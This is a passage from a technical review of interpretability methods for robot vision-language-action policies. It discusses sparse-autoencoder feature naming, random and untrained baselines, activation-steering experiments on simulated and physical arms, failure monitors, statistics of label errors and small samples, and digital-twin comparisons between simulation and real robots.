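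They then test every feature against every concept at four firing thresholds: 0, 10%, 20% and 30% of the feature's highest activation. A pairing qualifies if the feature fires at least 50 times with a precision of at least 0.9 and a recall of at least 0.05. If several pairings qualify, they name the feature after the concept with the highest recall.

The name must then pass the same limits on held-out episodes, and the feature must fire in at least five of them, with no more than half of its firings in any one. For OpenVLA, the held-out episodes used eight new starting arrangements and a tenth task that was not used in the fitting. Depending on the set of tasks, 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features kept their names in the new arrangements.

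### What the baselines rule out

A search this large can produce names by luck. For LingBot-VLA, another policy in the study, the dictionary has 3,072 features. With 74 concepts and four thresholds, that makes 909,312 combinations. Ahmed and colleagues therefore applied the same rule to several alternatives:

- Shuffled labels show how many names the search finds by chance.
- Random directions show whether almost any direction would do.
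- Raw coordinates show whether the policy's activations need a dictionary at all.
- An untrained copy of the policy shows which names come from the input and the network's design alone.

The table gives the number of concepts with at least one name that held. The range for LingBot-VLA's dictionary covers two fits, and the range for its raw coordinates covers rises and falls in a coordinate. π0.5's simulated results cover four tasks.

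| Policy and task | Dictionary | Raw coordinates | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot (simulated) | 37–39 | 22–29 | 14 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell (simulated) | 16–23 | 12–14 | 12 |
| π0.5, LIBERO (simulated) | 42–53 | 13–16 | 8–11 |
| π0.5, pot and lid (real robot) | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5, cups (real robot) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The real-robot rows cover only the vision-language backbone. Shuffled labels produced no concept names for LingBot-VLA or the real robot. For OpenVLA, no baseline produced any concept names, including the untrained copy of the model, whose dictionary left 84% of its features unused.

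The baselines also showed that some feature names mean little. On the real robot, some concepts, such as an open hand, were true at every action token at once. In the pot-and-lid task, 3,231 random directions in the action expert passed the rule for such concepts, compared with 61 dictionary features. The researchers counted these matches separately.

Research on language models shows why such comparisons are necessary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted SAEs to trained networks and to networks with random weights. They had a language model explain each feature and then predict where it fired. In many settings, its predictions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones.

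*SAEBench* (2025) found more favourable results for tests that use labels. Probes were 94% accurate on a trained language model and 84% accurate on a random one, and SAEs from the trained model did significantly better on most label-based tests than those from the random one. MIND's naming rule also depends on labels, which may be why the untrained OpenVLA failed completely.

Applying MIND's naming rule to two harder baselines would be a stricter test. The first is an SAE trained with some of its parts held at or near random values. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that such SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 on targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.72. Unlike a plain random direction, these SAEs can still learn when each of their nearly random directions should fire. The second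 is a network whose weights are randomized but keep the overall size of the trained weights. Heap and colleagues also found that such a network resembled the trained one more than a network with the original starting weights did.

Shuffling labels frame by frame destroys the order of events. A feature that only tracks time could then match the real labels better than the shuffled ones, because the robot usually grasps the lid at about the same point in every attempt. Swapping whole label sequences between attempts would keep that timing and reveal the problem.

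### Steering named features in simulation

A feature's name only describes when it fires, so Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether the feature affects the policy's actions. They fixed one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while OpenVLA ran a simulated task held out from fitting. For the twelve motion concepts that worked, the arm had moved 5 to 22 cm in the named direction after twenty steps. Using other features or random directions of equal size raised the share of steps in the named direction by at most 0.08. With a direction fitted to the labels, that share reached 0.95 to 1.00, about the same as with the single features.

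The two weaker cases were both downward motion, where one feature raised the share of downward steps from 0.34 to 0.68 in one set of tasks and from 0.35 to 0.54 in another. Summing all the features named for that motion raised both shares to 1.00. But for motion along −x, one feature reached 0.99 and the sum only 0.20.

In π0.5, steering the feature named for +x moved the arm the opposite way. It cut the share of +x steps to 0.06, compared with 0.48 for random features. Another feature was labeled −x, but the label was correct for at most 37% of its firings, far too few to justify naming the feature for −x. Steering it raised the share of +x steps to 1.00 but reduced the task's success rate from 1.00 to zero.

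For example, suppose an action is $a = 2x_1 - x_2$, and the network normally keeps $x_2$ equal to $x_1$. Then $a$ equals $x_2$, so a high $x_2$ perfectly predicts a high action, but raising $x_2$ alone lowers the action.

To find the causal direction in π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues calculated the gradient, which gives the change in activation that most increases the action. All nine named features they tested pointed partly against it. Four probes trained with labels did too, so the dictionary did not cause the reversal. Steering along the gradient raised the share of +x steps from 38% to 88%.

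### MIND on a physical robot

The physical robot, a Franka arm with a six-joint hand, ran a separate fine-tuned version of π0.5 for each of two tasks. The first task was to place a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, and the robot failed 11 of 19 attempts. The second was to stack two cups inside a third, and it failed 14 of 22.

Ahmed and colleagues derived the labels from arm kinematics, sensors in the hand's joints, and object masks with depth. A grasped object counted as carried only if its visible bottom rose by at least 5 cm. They left a label unknown if a measurement error could have changed it. A person checked the labels on 30 demonstrations and found no errors, and the number of completed steps matched the operator's count in every attempt.

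The researchers fitted a new dictionary for each robot task. Every activation on the robot contained the same large offset, which made up 88% to 95% of the activation's length, and they had to subtract it before the fit produced a suitable dictionary. Because the dictionaries are new, the features called "closing the hand" in simulation and on the robot have only their name and a test in common.

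The researchers tested the names on five held-out attempts per task. In the pot-and-lid task, 24 features in the backbone kept names for 11 state concepts, and four kept names for three decisions: closing the hand, opening it and moving down. In the cup task, 11 features kept names for five state concepts, and one kept its name for closing the hand. The researchers did not steer any of these features on the robot. Given the reversal in simulation, we can't infer from a feature's name which way steering it would move the arm.

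Probes detected every concept almost perfectly, with median AUCs of 0.99 or higher. In the pot-and-lid task, probes on an untrained π0.5 scored at chance in the action expert but still reached 0.87 in the backbone. The backbone's input includes the camera image and joint readings, which are also the sources of the labels, so a high probe score there partly reflects information already present in the sensor data.

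MIND also uses the named features to detect failures. At each step, it records whether each feature is on, how much it has been on over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has switched. A linear model normally turns these numbers into a failure score, but for π0.5 in simulation it uses a tree-based model. That version's AUC was 0.991, about the same as the 0.988 of a monitor that used the full activations.

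On the robot, the main monitors did little better than chance. MIND scored 0.70 on the pot-and-lid task and 0.60 on the cups, and the full activations scored 0.74 and 0.61. All four 95% intervals included 0.5, the score for guessing. The best of several other versions scored 0.84 and 0.70. It caught 8 of 11 failures on the pot-and-lid task and raised one false alarm in eight successful attempts. Although the researchers had specified all these versions in advance, picking the best tends to favour one that scored well by luck.

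The researchers blame the recordings, because an operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds and only 9% to 14% of its frames showed the failure, compared with 64% to 66% for OpenVLA in simulation. When they trained OpenVLA's monitor on as few attempts as they had from the real robot, it still reached a median of 0.86 to 1.00. This suggests the number of attempts was not the main problem, although the two experiments also differed in policy, tasks and cameras.

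Finally, a language model wrote an explanation of each failure from the record of named features. In three of the 11 pot-and-lid failures, the hand hid the lid, so the labels couldn't establish what had gone wrong. The explanations were correct for three of the other eight, while a simple fixed rule using the same record got four right. The main error was confusing never grasping the lid with not placing it, because features named for holding the lid fired briefly even when the hand had never grasped it.

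### How label errors change precision

Finding no errors in 30 demonstrations doesn't mean that the labels are perfect. If a share $q$ of demonstrations contained an error, the chance of finding none in 30 would be $(1-q)^{30}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095 ,$$

so an error rate of up to about 9.5% remains plausible, with one-sided 95% confidence. The "rule of three", which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes for drug trials, gives nearly the same answer: 3 divided by 30, or 10%. To bring the limit down to 1%, researchers would need 299 demonstrations without an error. Demonstrations also usually go well, so they say little about labels during a failure, when the hand may be hiding the lid.

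Errors on individual frames affect the measured precision directly. If a share $e$ of labels is wrong at random, a feature with true precision $P$ has a measured precision of

$$P' = P(1-e) + (1-P)\,e .$$

If the labels are wrong on 5% of frames, a feature with a true precision of 0.95 has a measured precision of $0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905$, just above a limit of 0.90. At an error rate of 10%, even a perfect feature would have a measured precision of exactly 0.90. If researchers know the error rate $e$ and the errors are random, they can recover the true precision $P$ from the measured precision $P'$ with $P = (P'-e)/(1-2e)$.

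Label errors can lower measured recall more when the property is rare. Suppose the robot grasps the lid in 5% of frames, and the feature has a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.95. If a random 5% of the labels are wrong, half of the frames labelled as grasps are not grasps, and the measured recall falls to 0.40.

Leaving doubtful frames unlabeled reduces such errors but makes a feature's precision less certain. Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 frames, of which 800 are labeled, and the feature is correct on 760 of those. Its measured precision is 0.95, but its precision over all 1,000 frames could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.96, depending on the other 200. The unlabeled frames may well be the difficult ones, so researchers should report how many there are.

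### Why attempts are the sample

At 20 steps a second, five attempts of 30 seconds each produce 3,000 frames. These are far fewer than 3,000 independent tests, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. A standard approximation for $N$ attempts of $m$ frames is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{Nm}{1+(m-1)\rho} ,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two frames of the same attempt. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 3,000 frames are worth about ten independent ones. Recording at 40 steps a second would double the frames and add almost no information.

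The same issue affects how researchers divide their data. On the robot, Ahmed and colleagues alternated frames between fitting the dictionary and choosing names. Each frame used for naming was only a twentieth of a second from one used for fitting, so the real test is how well the names hold up on the separate held-out attempts.

Five attempts are still very few. Even if a name held in all five, it could hold in as few as 55% of future attempts, again with one-sided 95% confidence. Three correct failure explanations out of eight are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%.

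Robot evaluations have the same difficulty. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, estimates that a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way after ten attempts, and by about 10 after 100. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) describes simulated factory runs in which each job starts from the state the previous job left. It recommends treating the whole run as the unit of analysis, or at least accounting for the dependence between jobs.

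The right unit also depends on the claim. For claims about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends counting each object once, however many times the robot handles it. If a "lid grasped" feature worked in 100 attempts with the same lid, those attempts would count as one object. Researchers can calculate an interval for the feature's precision on that lid by repeatedly drawing whole attempts at random, with all their frames, and recomputing the precision each time. To claim that the feature works for lids in general, they would have to record attempts with several lids and draw lids at random instead.

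## Does steering a physical robot confirm what a feature means?

Steering experiments show that some features influence what a physical robot does, but they rarely confirm what those features mean. Steering is an appealing test because it doesn't require labels for the scene. If a feature means "move slowly", raising it should slow the arm, and a researcher can check that with the joint sensors alone. Researchers computed a direction in simulation and applied it unchanged to a real robot in only one of the studies below. In the others, they found the directions in the robot's own model or in real recordings.

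Names for motions are easier to test this way than names for facts about the scene. To test "bowl grasped", a researcher first has to guess what the policy does after a grasp. Raising the feature while the hand is empty might make the arm go through the lifting motion anyway, or it might have no effect because the camera image still shows the bowl on the table. None of these studies steered a feature named for a fact about the scene on a physical robot.

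### Directions named by words

In *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*, Häon and colleagues read names directly from a policy's weights. Each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part, whose output is a sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i .$$

The input $x$ determines the strengths $f_i$, but training fixes each value vector $w_i$. The VLAs in this study output actions as tokens, so their vocabulary contains both words and actions, and the researchers could calculate which tokens each vector promotes most. A vector that promotes "slow", "slowest" and "calm" gets the name "slow". To steer, they chose a group $S$ of vectors with similar names and set their strengths to a fixed value $\alpha$, which changes the layer's output by

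$$\Delta = \sum_{i \in S} \big(\alpha - f_i(x)\big)\, w_i .$$

The first steering test was in simulation, on a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for ten long LIBERO tasks, with ten attempts per task for each setting. On average, the "fast" groups moved the hand 27.73% farther than the "slow" groups. All ten comparisons had p-values below 0.001, but the effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 standard deviations, so at least one comparison showed no useful effect. If each attempt counted as one data point, 100 pairs with an effect of 0.09 would give a t-value of about 0.9, far from significant. The analysis may have counted individual time steps instead, which would overstate the evidence.

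For the physical test, Häon and colleagues used a different policy, π0-FAST, on a UR5 arm. They fine-tuned one version on 75 recordings of the arm carrying a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high height, and another on 120 recordings of it moving a toy seal to a plate at three speeds. The instructions never mentioned height or speed. The researchers carried over only their method from simulation, and used these fine-tuned models to pick six new value vectors for each of "low", "high", "slow" and "fast". They set the vectors' strengths to 10.

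Each condition had ten attempts. The "low" vectors produced the lowest paths and the "slow" vectors the slowest movements, but the "high" and "fast" vectors produced movements much like those without steering. The researchers suggest that the policy's normal movements may already count as high and fast. Adding the corresponding word to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering, and six random vectors at the same strength changed little.

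In the speed test, the researchers computed an action for every condition at each step but executed only the unsteered one. The "slow" vectors shortened the commanded movements on real camera images, but the arm never carried out those shortened movements, so the result is not quite a test of physical steering. In the height test, the robot did execute the steered actions.

The random control was also probably too weak. Suppose each vector has length one and an activation normally near zero. Six vectors that point the same way add up to a length of 6, while six random ones, which are nearly perpendicular, add up to only about $\sqrt{6}$, or 2.4. Vectors with similar names are likely to point in similar directions, so the named group can produce a much larger push than the random group at the same strength.

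Some of the names were ambiguous too. One of the "slow" vectors also promoted several action tokens, so it could have changed the movement directly. One of the "low" vectors promoted both "low" and "high".

Häon and colleagues also compared π0-FAST before and after fine-tuning on DROID. Almost all the largest changes in the tokens the vectors promoted involved actions rather than words. A vector's name could therefore stay the same after fine-tuning on real data while its effect on the robot changed. The researchers found that a vector's meaning could shift across models and tasks.

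### A retest on another robot

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin and colleagues tried the same method on one arm of a Mobile ALOHA robot running a fine-tuned π0.5. The table held red and yellow chips, and the instruction, "Approach the chips", named neither colour. They set six vectors associated with "red" or "yellow" to a strength of 10 and measured which chips the hand came closer to. Over ten attempts per condition, the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better than steering, the reverse of the result on the UR5.

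Differences between the two experiments could explain this. They used different policies and different tasks, choosing a target and slowing down. The usual instructions in the chip task also named a colour, whereas the UR5 recordings never came with words such as "low". The retest therefore doesn't refute the earlier result, but it shows that vectors with clear names don't always have the expected effect.

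Jin and colleagues also steered SAE features on this robot. They fitted the dictionaries to recordings from the robot itself, so these weren't the features they had studied in simulation. Suppressing selected features in the last layer of the action expert left the hand farther from the chips named in the instruction. Steering in earlier layers gave noisier results.

These features clearly affect how the arm approaches the target, but the distance would also grow if suppressing them disrupted the arm's movement. An arm that went smoothly to the other colour would be more specific evidence of what the features mean. The researchers describe the trials as a probe of causal sensitivity and leave reliable control of the target to future work.

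### Steering towards success

Other methods choose a direction by its relation to success rather than by a name. *SteerAct* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with 24 attempts at a task, labelled as successes or failures. The method selects the one SAE feature whose rises and falls differ most between the two groups. While the robot works, the method raises or lowers this feature to make its pattern more like the one in the successful attempts. Across simulated and physical tasks, this improved success by about 10% relative to the unsteered policies, a gain that would raise a 50% success rate to 55%.

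Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) use many directions at once in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*. They fit a filter that keeps the directions along which activations vary a lot in successful attempts but not in failed ones. They tested π0.5 on a physical arm, with 15 attempts each at opening a drawer, closing a microwave and putting a toy duck in a cabinet. Average success rose by about 40 percentage points.

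Both methods use attempts at the same task they are meant to improve, so neither tests whether a feature found in simulation works on a physical robot. Neither makes a claim about what a feature means that the robot's movement could contradict. A feature active before failures might represent a slipping bowl, poor light or an arm moving too slowly, and steering it could help in all three cases. Zhou and colleagues may also increase a feature at one moment and decrease it at another, so their method doesn't predict a single kind of movement.

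*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) treats steering as feedback control, in which the robot's behaviour determines the next adjustment. This may be a good way to control a robot, but it is a weaker test of what a feature means. If a controller keeps adjusting the steering strength until the arm reaches a chosen speed, reaching that speed is not independent evidence that the feature represents speed.

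### Redirecting a robot to another object

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) makes a more specific prediction. It uses block-sparse featurizers, which resemble SAEs except that each feature is a small group of directions, usually three, so one feature can represent, for example, a position in space instead of a single quantity. The researchers ran real DROID recordings through MolmoAct2, an open VLA, and fitted the featurizers to about 50 million activations.

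They then looked for small sets of features that change which object the policy reaches for. With the instruction "pick up the banana", they replaced the selected features' values at the word "banana" with their values for "apple". They chose the features for each pair of objects using two layouts with the objects' positions swapped, then kept the same features when testing new scenes and a longer instruction. In 60 attempts with three pairs of objects, the arm always went for the substituted object and put it in the basket 93.3% of the time. With ordinary SAE features, it went for the substituted object 88.3% of the time and put it in the basket 75.0% of the time.

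Steering these features made the arm pick up a different object and finish the task with it, which disruption alone would rarely do. This is good evidence that the features encode which object was requested. However, the researchers selected the features because they redirected the policy, so the test doesn't validate names given to features by looking at images. It is also unclear from the description of these trials whether the arm was physical or simulated.

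The study includes a clearer hardware test that doesn't involve pushing activations. In recordings of a real robot running π0.5, one feature was active at 56 of 81 moments when the robot was recovering from a failed grasp, and at none of 25 moments of successful grasping. The researchers used the feature to find similar moments in DROID, then trained a new policy that didn't learn from the actions at those moments, which made up 1.38% of the action tokens. To test the policy, they closed the robot's gripper before a grasp and timed how long the policy took to reopen it.

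The average was 12.93 seconds, compared with 3.13 seconds for a policy trained on everything. Other ways of choosing the moments to leave out gave 3.45 to 5.74 seconds. The paper's text gives different averages for the main comparison, 14.25 and 1.89 seconds, but the difference is in the same direction. When nobody interfered with the gripper, the new policy completed all 20 attempts.

The researchers removed the moments when the feature fires from the training data, and this specifically slowed recovery. That result supports "recovery from a failed grasp" as a description of when the feature fires. It doesn't show that the feature causes recovery in the original policy, because the researchers changed the training data and not the feature.

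### A direction carried over from simulation

The direct transfer comes from navigation, where a robot follows written instructions through a building. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) studies a policy that sometimes writes out its reasoning before it acts. In simulation, the researchers computed an average direction that makes the policy reason first. In tests with altered images, steering along this direction produced reasoning in 20% to 100% of cases, depending on the condition, compared with 1.6% to 3.0% for random vectors.

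The researchers then used the same direction on a real robot, with the same weights but a different camera. In 40 trials across eight scenes, the robot first ran without steering. When an operator judged that it had made a wrong choice or was stuck in a loop, the researchers steered the policy to reason about what to do. They report that this significantly improved success.

The direction's effect on reasoning carried over to the real world. Its effect on success is harder to judge, because steering always came after a failure and some robots might have recovered with more time or a second attempt. The policy writes its reasoning in words, so researchers can see directly whether steering changed it. They can't check a direction for a grasp or a slipping bowl this way, and such a direction could depend far more on physical details that the simulator gets wrong.

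### Separating meaning from disruption

Strong steering can move activations to values they never naturally reach, where the policy may behave strangely whichever direction they were moved in. To estimate how much this matters, Jin and colleagues suppressed SAE features in simulation, then moved the activations equally far in other directions. The table shows the results for the last layer of π0.5's action expert, over 20 tasks with ten starting positions each.

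| Direction | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.0% | 97.5–100.0% |
| SAE feature | 77.0% | 74.0–80.0% |
| Principal component | 79.5% | 78.5–80.0% |
| Single coordinate | 83.0% | 81.0–84.5% |
| Random direction | 89.0% | 86.0–91.5% |

Steering with the SAE feature reduced success by 22 points, but a random direction reduced it by 10, and a principal component reduced it almost as much as the feature. In OpenVLA, steering with any of these directions did not clearly change success. Buurmeijer and colleagues found that action-related features were hard to separate linearly in OpenVLA but easy to recover from π0.5, so steering may have no effect in OpenVLA because no single direction represents the property.

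Testing a feature on another task can also show that its name is too specific. When Jin and colleagues partly suppressed π0.5 features chosen for events in one task, success fell by 24.0 points on that task and by 26.9 points on a different one. The features probably contribute to movements that many tasks share.

Testing a feature at several steering strengths gives more information than testing it at a single large one. In simulation, Jin and colleagues scaled a feature in π0.5 by different amounts while the arm put a bowl on a stove, using the same 30 new starting positions for each amount.

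| Scale of the feature | Change in the bowl's maximum height | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −14.1 cm | 0 of 30 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 cm | 29 of 30 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0 | 30 of 30 |
| 1.5 | +0.9 cm | 29 of 30 |
| 2 | +0.6 cm | 30 of 30 |

The robot failed every trial in the top row, so that row provides little evidence about height. Between 0.5 and 1.5, the robot kept succeeding, and the bowl rose higher with each increase in dose. At 1.5, the bowl rose 2.2 cm higher than when the researchers amplified a random feature by the same factor. But amplifying the feature under an unrelated instruction did not make the arm lift the bowl higher. The feature can therefore adjust a lift already under way, but the name "lift the bowl" would overstate what it does.

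Reversing the push is another useful check. Suppose that pushing along a "low" direction lowers the arm's path by 4 cm, and pushing equally hard the opposite way lowers it by 2 cm. We can split the change in height $E$ into two parts:

$$\frac{E(\alpha) - E(-\alpha)}{2} = \frac{-4 - (-2)}{2} = -1 \text{ cm}, \qquad \frac{E(\alpha) + E(-\alpha)}{2} = \frac{-4 + (-2)}{2} = -3 \text{ cm}.$$

Only 1 cm of the drop depends on the sign of the steering. The other 3 cm occurs with either sign and looks more like disruption.

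Researchers also need to choose the direction before they see its effect, because with enough features to choose from, some will change almost any movement. In an earlier test of bowl height, Jin and colleagues tried three features from their rankings and three random ones on each of two tasks. The two features that stood out raised the bowl by 7.2 and 6.1 cm, and the second was a random pick.

A researcher can compare a fixed direction with $N$ random ones. If the direction's name is irrelevant to its effect, it has a $1/(N+1)$ chance of beating them all. That chance is 50% with one random direction, so the researcher needs 19 to bring it down to 5%.

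Even a successful, well-controlled steering test shows only that changing the feature changes the action. The feature may normally represent something else that leads to the same action, such as an obstacle that makes the arm slow down. A steering test that fails on a robot may refute a claim about what the feature causes without refuting a claim about when it fires. In simulation, for example, Ahmed and colleagues' features for π0.5 reliably predicted the arm's next movement, but steering them could move the arm in the opposite direction.

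### Risk and the number of trials

These controls are time-consuming on a physical robot. Testing nineteen random directions ten times each would take 190 attempts, not counting those needed to test the named feature at several doses.

Strong doses are also dangerous. In simulation, Jin and colleagues found that success could collapse over a narrow range of doses and that the arm sometimes became unstable, so they limited the range on the real robot to protect the equipment and people nearby. But safer doses have smaller effects that are harder to detect. If the arm's maximum height varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 3 cm, ten attempts per condition can reliably detect only differences of about 3.8 cm or more. Detecting a 1 cm difference would take about 140 attempts per condition.

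Shorter pushes could reduce the risk. Jin and colleagues switched off features in simulated attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. The success rate fell to 16.7% when the feature stayed off throughout, but only to 83.9% when it was off for ten steps near the end. A short push also gives the robot less time to drift into unfamiliar situations, so the first change in its motion is easier to interpret.

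Researchers can avoid the physical risk entirely by computing steered actions without executing them, as Häon and colleagues did for speed. They can test every direction and steering strength on the same real image, so differences between attempts can't obscure a small effect. They could compare many random directions this way, then run only the named feature and a few controls on the moving arm.

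## Can matched scenes and physical experiments test an interpretation?

Researchers can test an interpretation by running the same network in a real scene and a simulated copy of it, by changing one property of the real scene by a known amount, or by rehearsing the test in a second simulator. Any of these can show that a feature doesn't respond to what its name implies. So far, researchers have mostly used them to compare success rates rather than features.

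### Matching events in a digital twin

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular real scene and robot. *SimFoundry* (2026) distinguishes it from a digital cousin, which has similar objects and allows similar actions but doesn't copy the scene. A cousin may be enough to compare success rates, but comparing a feature grasp by grasp requires a twin, because moving a bowl a few centimetres changes both the image and the moment of contact.

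Suppose a researcher wants to test a "bowl grasped" feature with direction $w$. In a replay, they move the simulated arm and bowl through the positions recorded on the real robot and render an image for every real frame. The network processes both versions, and the difference in the feature's score at time $t$ is

$$\delta_t = w^\top h(z_t^{\mathrm{real}}) - w^\top h(z_t^{\mathrm{twin}}).$$

If the recorded positions are accurate, the bowl is in the same place in both versions, so $\delta_t$ measures the effect of appearance and sensor errors alone.

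In a free run, the policy controls both arms itself. The two runs soon diverge, so the researcher has to align them by events such as first contact, grasp and lift instead of by time step. If the scores agree in the replay but the feature fires differently in the free runs, the two arms probably reached different situations.

Totals can hide such differences. If the feature fires on 32 of 40 matched grasps in each world, its hit rate is 0.80 in both. But it could miss the same eight grasps both times, or eight in the twin and a different eight on the robot. In the second case, it fires in one world but not the other on 16 of the 40 grasps.

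### The same weights in two worlds

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five policies in a simulated twin and on a physical SO-101, a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120–150. Each policy used the same weights in both settings. Four were VLAs fine-tuned only on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was a language-model agent that wrote code to control the arm and handed grasping to one of the VLAs, Galaxea 0.5. Each policy attempted the same 45 layouts once in simulation and once on the real arm, with tasks such as putting objects in a bin or placing one object between two others. To match the layouts, Hickok projected the outlines of the simulated objects into the real overhead camera's view.

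| Policy | Successes in the twin | Successes on the robot | Layouts with the same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Galaxea 0.5 | 38 of 45 | 29 of 45 | 34 of 45 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 | 24 of 45 | 29 of 45 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 | 11 of 45 | 25 of 45 |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 | 8 of 45 | 29 of 45 |
| MolmoAct2 | 11 of 45 | 7 of 45 | 41 of 45 |

The five policies ranked in the same order in the twin as on the real robot. Five policies can be ranked in 120 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But π0.5 beat MolmoAct2 by only one success on the robot, and when Hickok gave partial credit for putting four objects in a bin, the rank correlation fell from 1.00 to 0.90. The twin also overestimated every policy's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points.

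Outcomes on individual layouts matched less well. In 57 of the 67 disagreements, the policy succeeded in the twin but failed on the robot. MolmoAct2 had the highest agreement mainly because it failed on 34 of the layouts in both worlds. Two failures would count as agreement even if their causes differed, such as picking the wrong object in the twin and letting the object slip on the robot.

Hickok compared outcomes, not activations, so it can't show whether a policy succeeded for the same reasons in simulation and the real world. Another of its experiments shows how little we can infer from similar success rates. Hickok fine-tuned one copy of GR00T N1.6 on simulated demonstrations and another on real ones, then tested the first in simulation and the second in the real world. Across 15 combinations of task and object type, their success rates had a correlation of 0.86. But these were two different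 networks, whose features need not match. Both may have failed more often in the same conditions because unfamiliar objects and precise placements are hard for most policies.

A test of features would also need more closely matched scenes. Hickok ran the twin with its standard background but put the real arm in surroundings that were not in the training data. If a feature had fired differently on the robot, the new background could have caused the difference.

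### Comparisons inside the network

In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) did examine a policy's internals. They replayed a real robot's trajectory in simulation and gave both the real and the simulated images to π0, the predecessor of π0.5. They compared the attention maps in its action expert, which show how much weight the network gives to each part of an image. The cosine similarity between the real and simulated maps was 0.85, averaged over about 280 frames and all layers and attention heads.

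This number is hard to judge without a baseline. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated maps have a positive similarity. If the weights in two unrelated maps were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, their similarity would be about 0.75. Concentrated maps would have a lower baseline. One attention head could also behave quite differently on real images without changing the average much.

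*A Study on Quantifying Sim2Real Image Gap in Autonomous Driving Simulations* (2023) includes such baselines for a network that finds road lanes, using a different similarity score. In the network's second encoder layer, attention maps for real images scored 0.96 against maps for other real images and 0.73 against maps for random images. In the fourth layer, the scores were 0.99 and 0.50. The same score can therefore be close to the random baseline in one layer and far above it in another.

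*ReVeal* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared real photographs with images of a reconstructed scene from the same camera positions, measuring how similar their outputs were in two image encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The best of three reconstruction methods gave a DINOv2 similarity of 0.70, and the worst gave 0.50. Policies' success in the better reconstructions also agreed more closely with their success on the real robot, although the methods differed mainly in how they rebuilt the background. Because these scores measure overall similarity, they don't show how much of the difference between real and reconstructed images lies along the "bowl grasped" direction.

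*VLaRL* (2026) describes a similar gap inside a VLA: simulated and real observations can produce different distributions of activations even when the task state is similar. The method learns to map the simulated activations towards the real ones. Such a mapping might help researchers transfer a probe to the robot, but they would have to test both the mapping and the probe. None of these comparisons involves a named feature.

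### Errors in the twin

If a feature behaves differently in simulation and the real world, the cause may be an inaccurate twin. Hickok's simulated bin was much heavier than the real one, which the robot could easily knock out of place. Many of the larger simulated objects were 0.7 to 0.9 times their real size. A feature for "gripper wide open" might correctly fire more often on the real robot because the real objects are bigger.

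Researchers can check a twin without involving the policy. *JoyAI-Sim* (2026) replays a real robot's recorded commands in the twin and compares where the objects end up. *A Sim-to-Real Integration Pipeline for Training and Deployment* (2026) instead runs a simulated expert's movements on a real arm, and provides 200 pairs of cube-pushing trajectories. Such checks can only reveal errors that affect the conditions they test. For example, Wang and colleagues calibrated their simulated robot on movements without contact, so that calibration can't reveal an error in the friction between gripper and bowl.

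Tuning a simulated twin to the policy's behaviour can make the test circular. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy performed as well as possible. This is reasonable for predicting success. But if a researcher adjusted the lighting until a feature fired on every simulated grasp, the feature's hit rate in the twin would reflect the tuning.

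In *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a little fine-tuning in simulation raised the average rank correlation between simulated and real results from 0.700 to 0.875. But fine-tuning changes the policy, so a researcher would have to run the fine-tuned version on the robot too before comparing features.

In *Real-is-Sim* (2025), a digital twin updates itself 60 times a second from real measurements. The policy controls the simulated arm, and the physical arm follows. The policy's inputs come from the simulator's state, for example as object positions or rendered images, so it never processes real camera images. Its features are therefore only as accurate as the twin's tracking of the real scene.

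A twin can also supply training labels for a model that later runs without the twin. *TwinBridge* (2026) uses simulated contact, alignment and insertion to train a model that estimates progress from images, then freezes the model and uses it on the real robot. Researchers could compare a feature with this model's output, but a disagreement wouldn't show which of the two was wrong.

### Correcting many twin episodes with a few real ones

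An imperfect twin can still be useful if researchers measure its average error. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method, combines many easily obtained predictions with a few reliable measurements. Badithela and colleagues applied it to robots, using simulated episodes as the predictions and real trials as the measurements. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also uses it, with twins built by Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a scene from photographs as a cloud of small coloured blobs.

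Badithela and colleagues estimated success, but the same method works for features. Let $f$ be the share of grasp frames in a twin episode on which the feature fires, and $Y$ the same share in the matching real episode. With $N$ twin episodes and $n$ separate pairs, the estimate for the real robot is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

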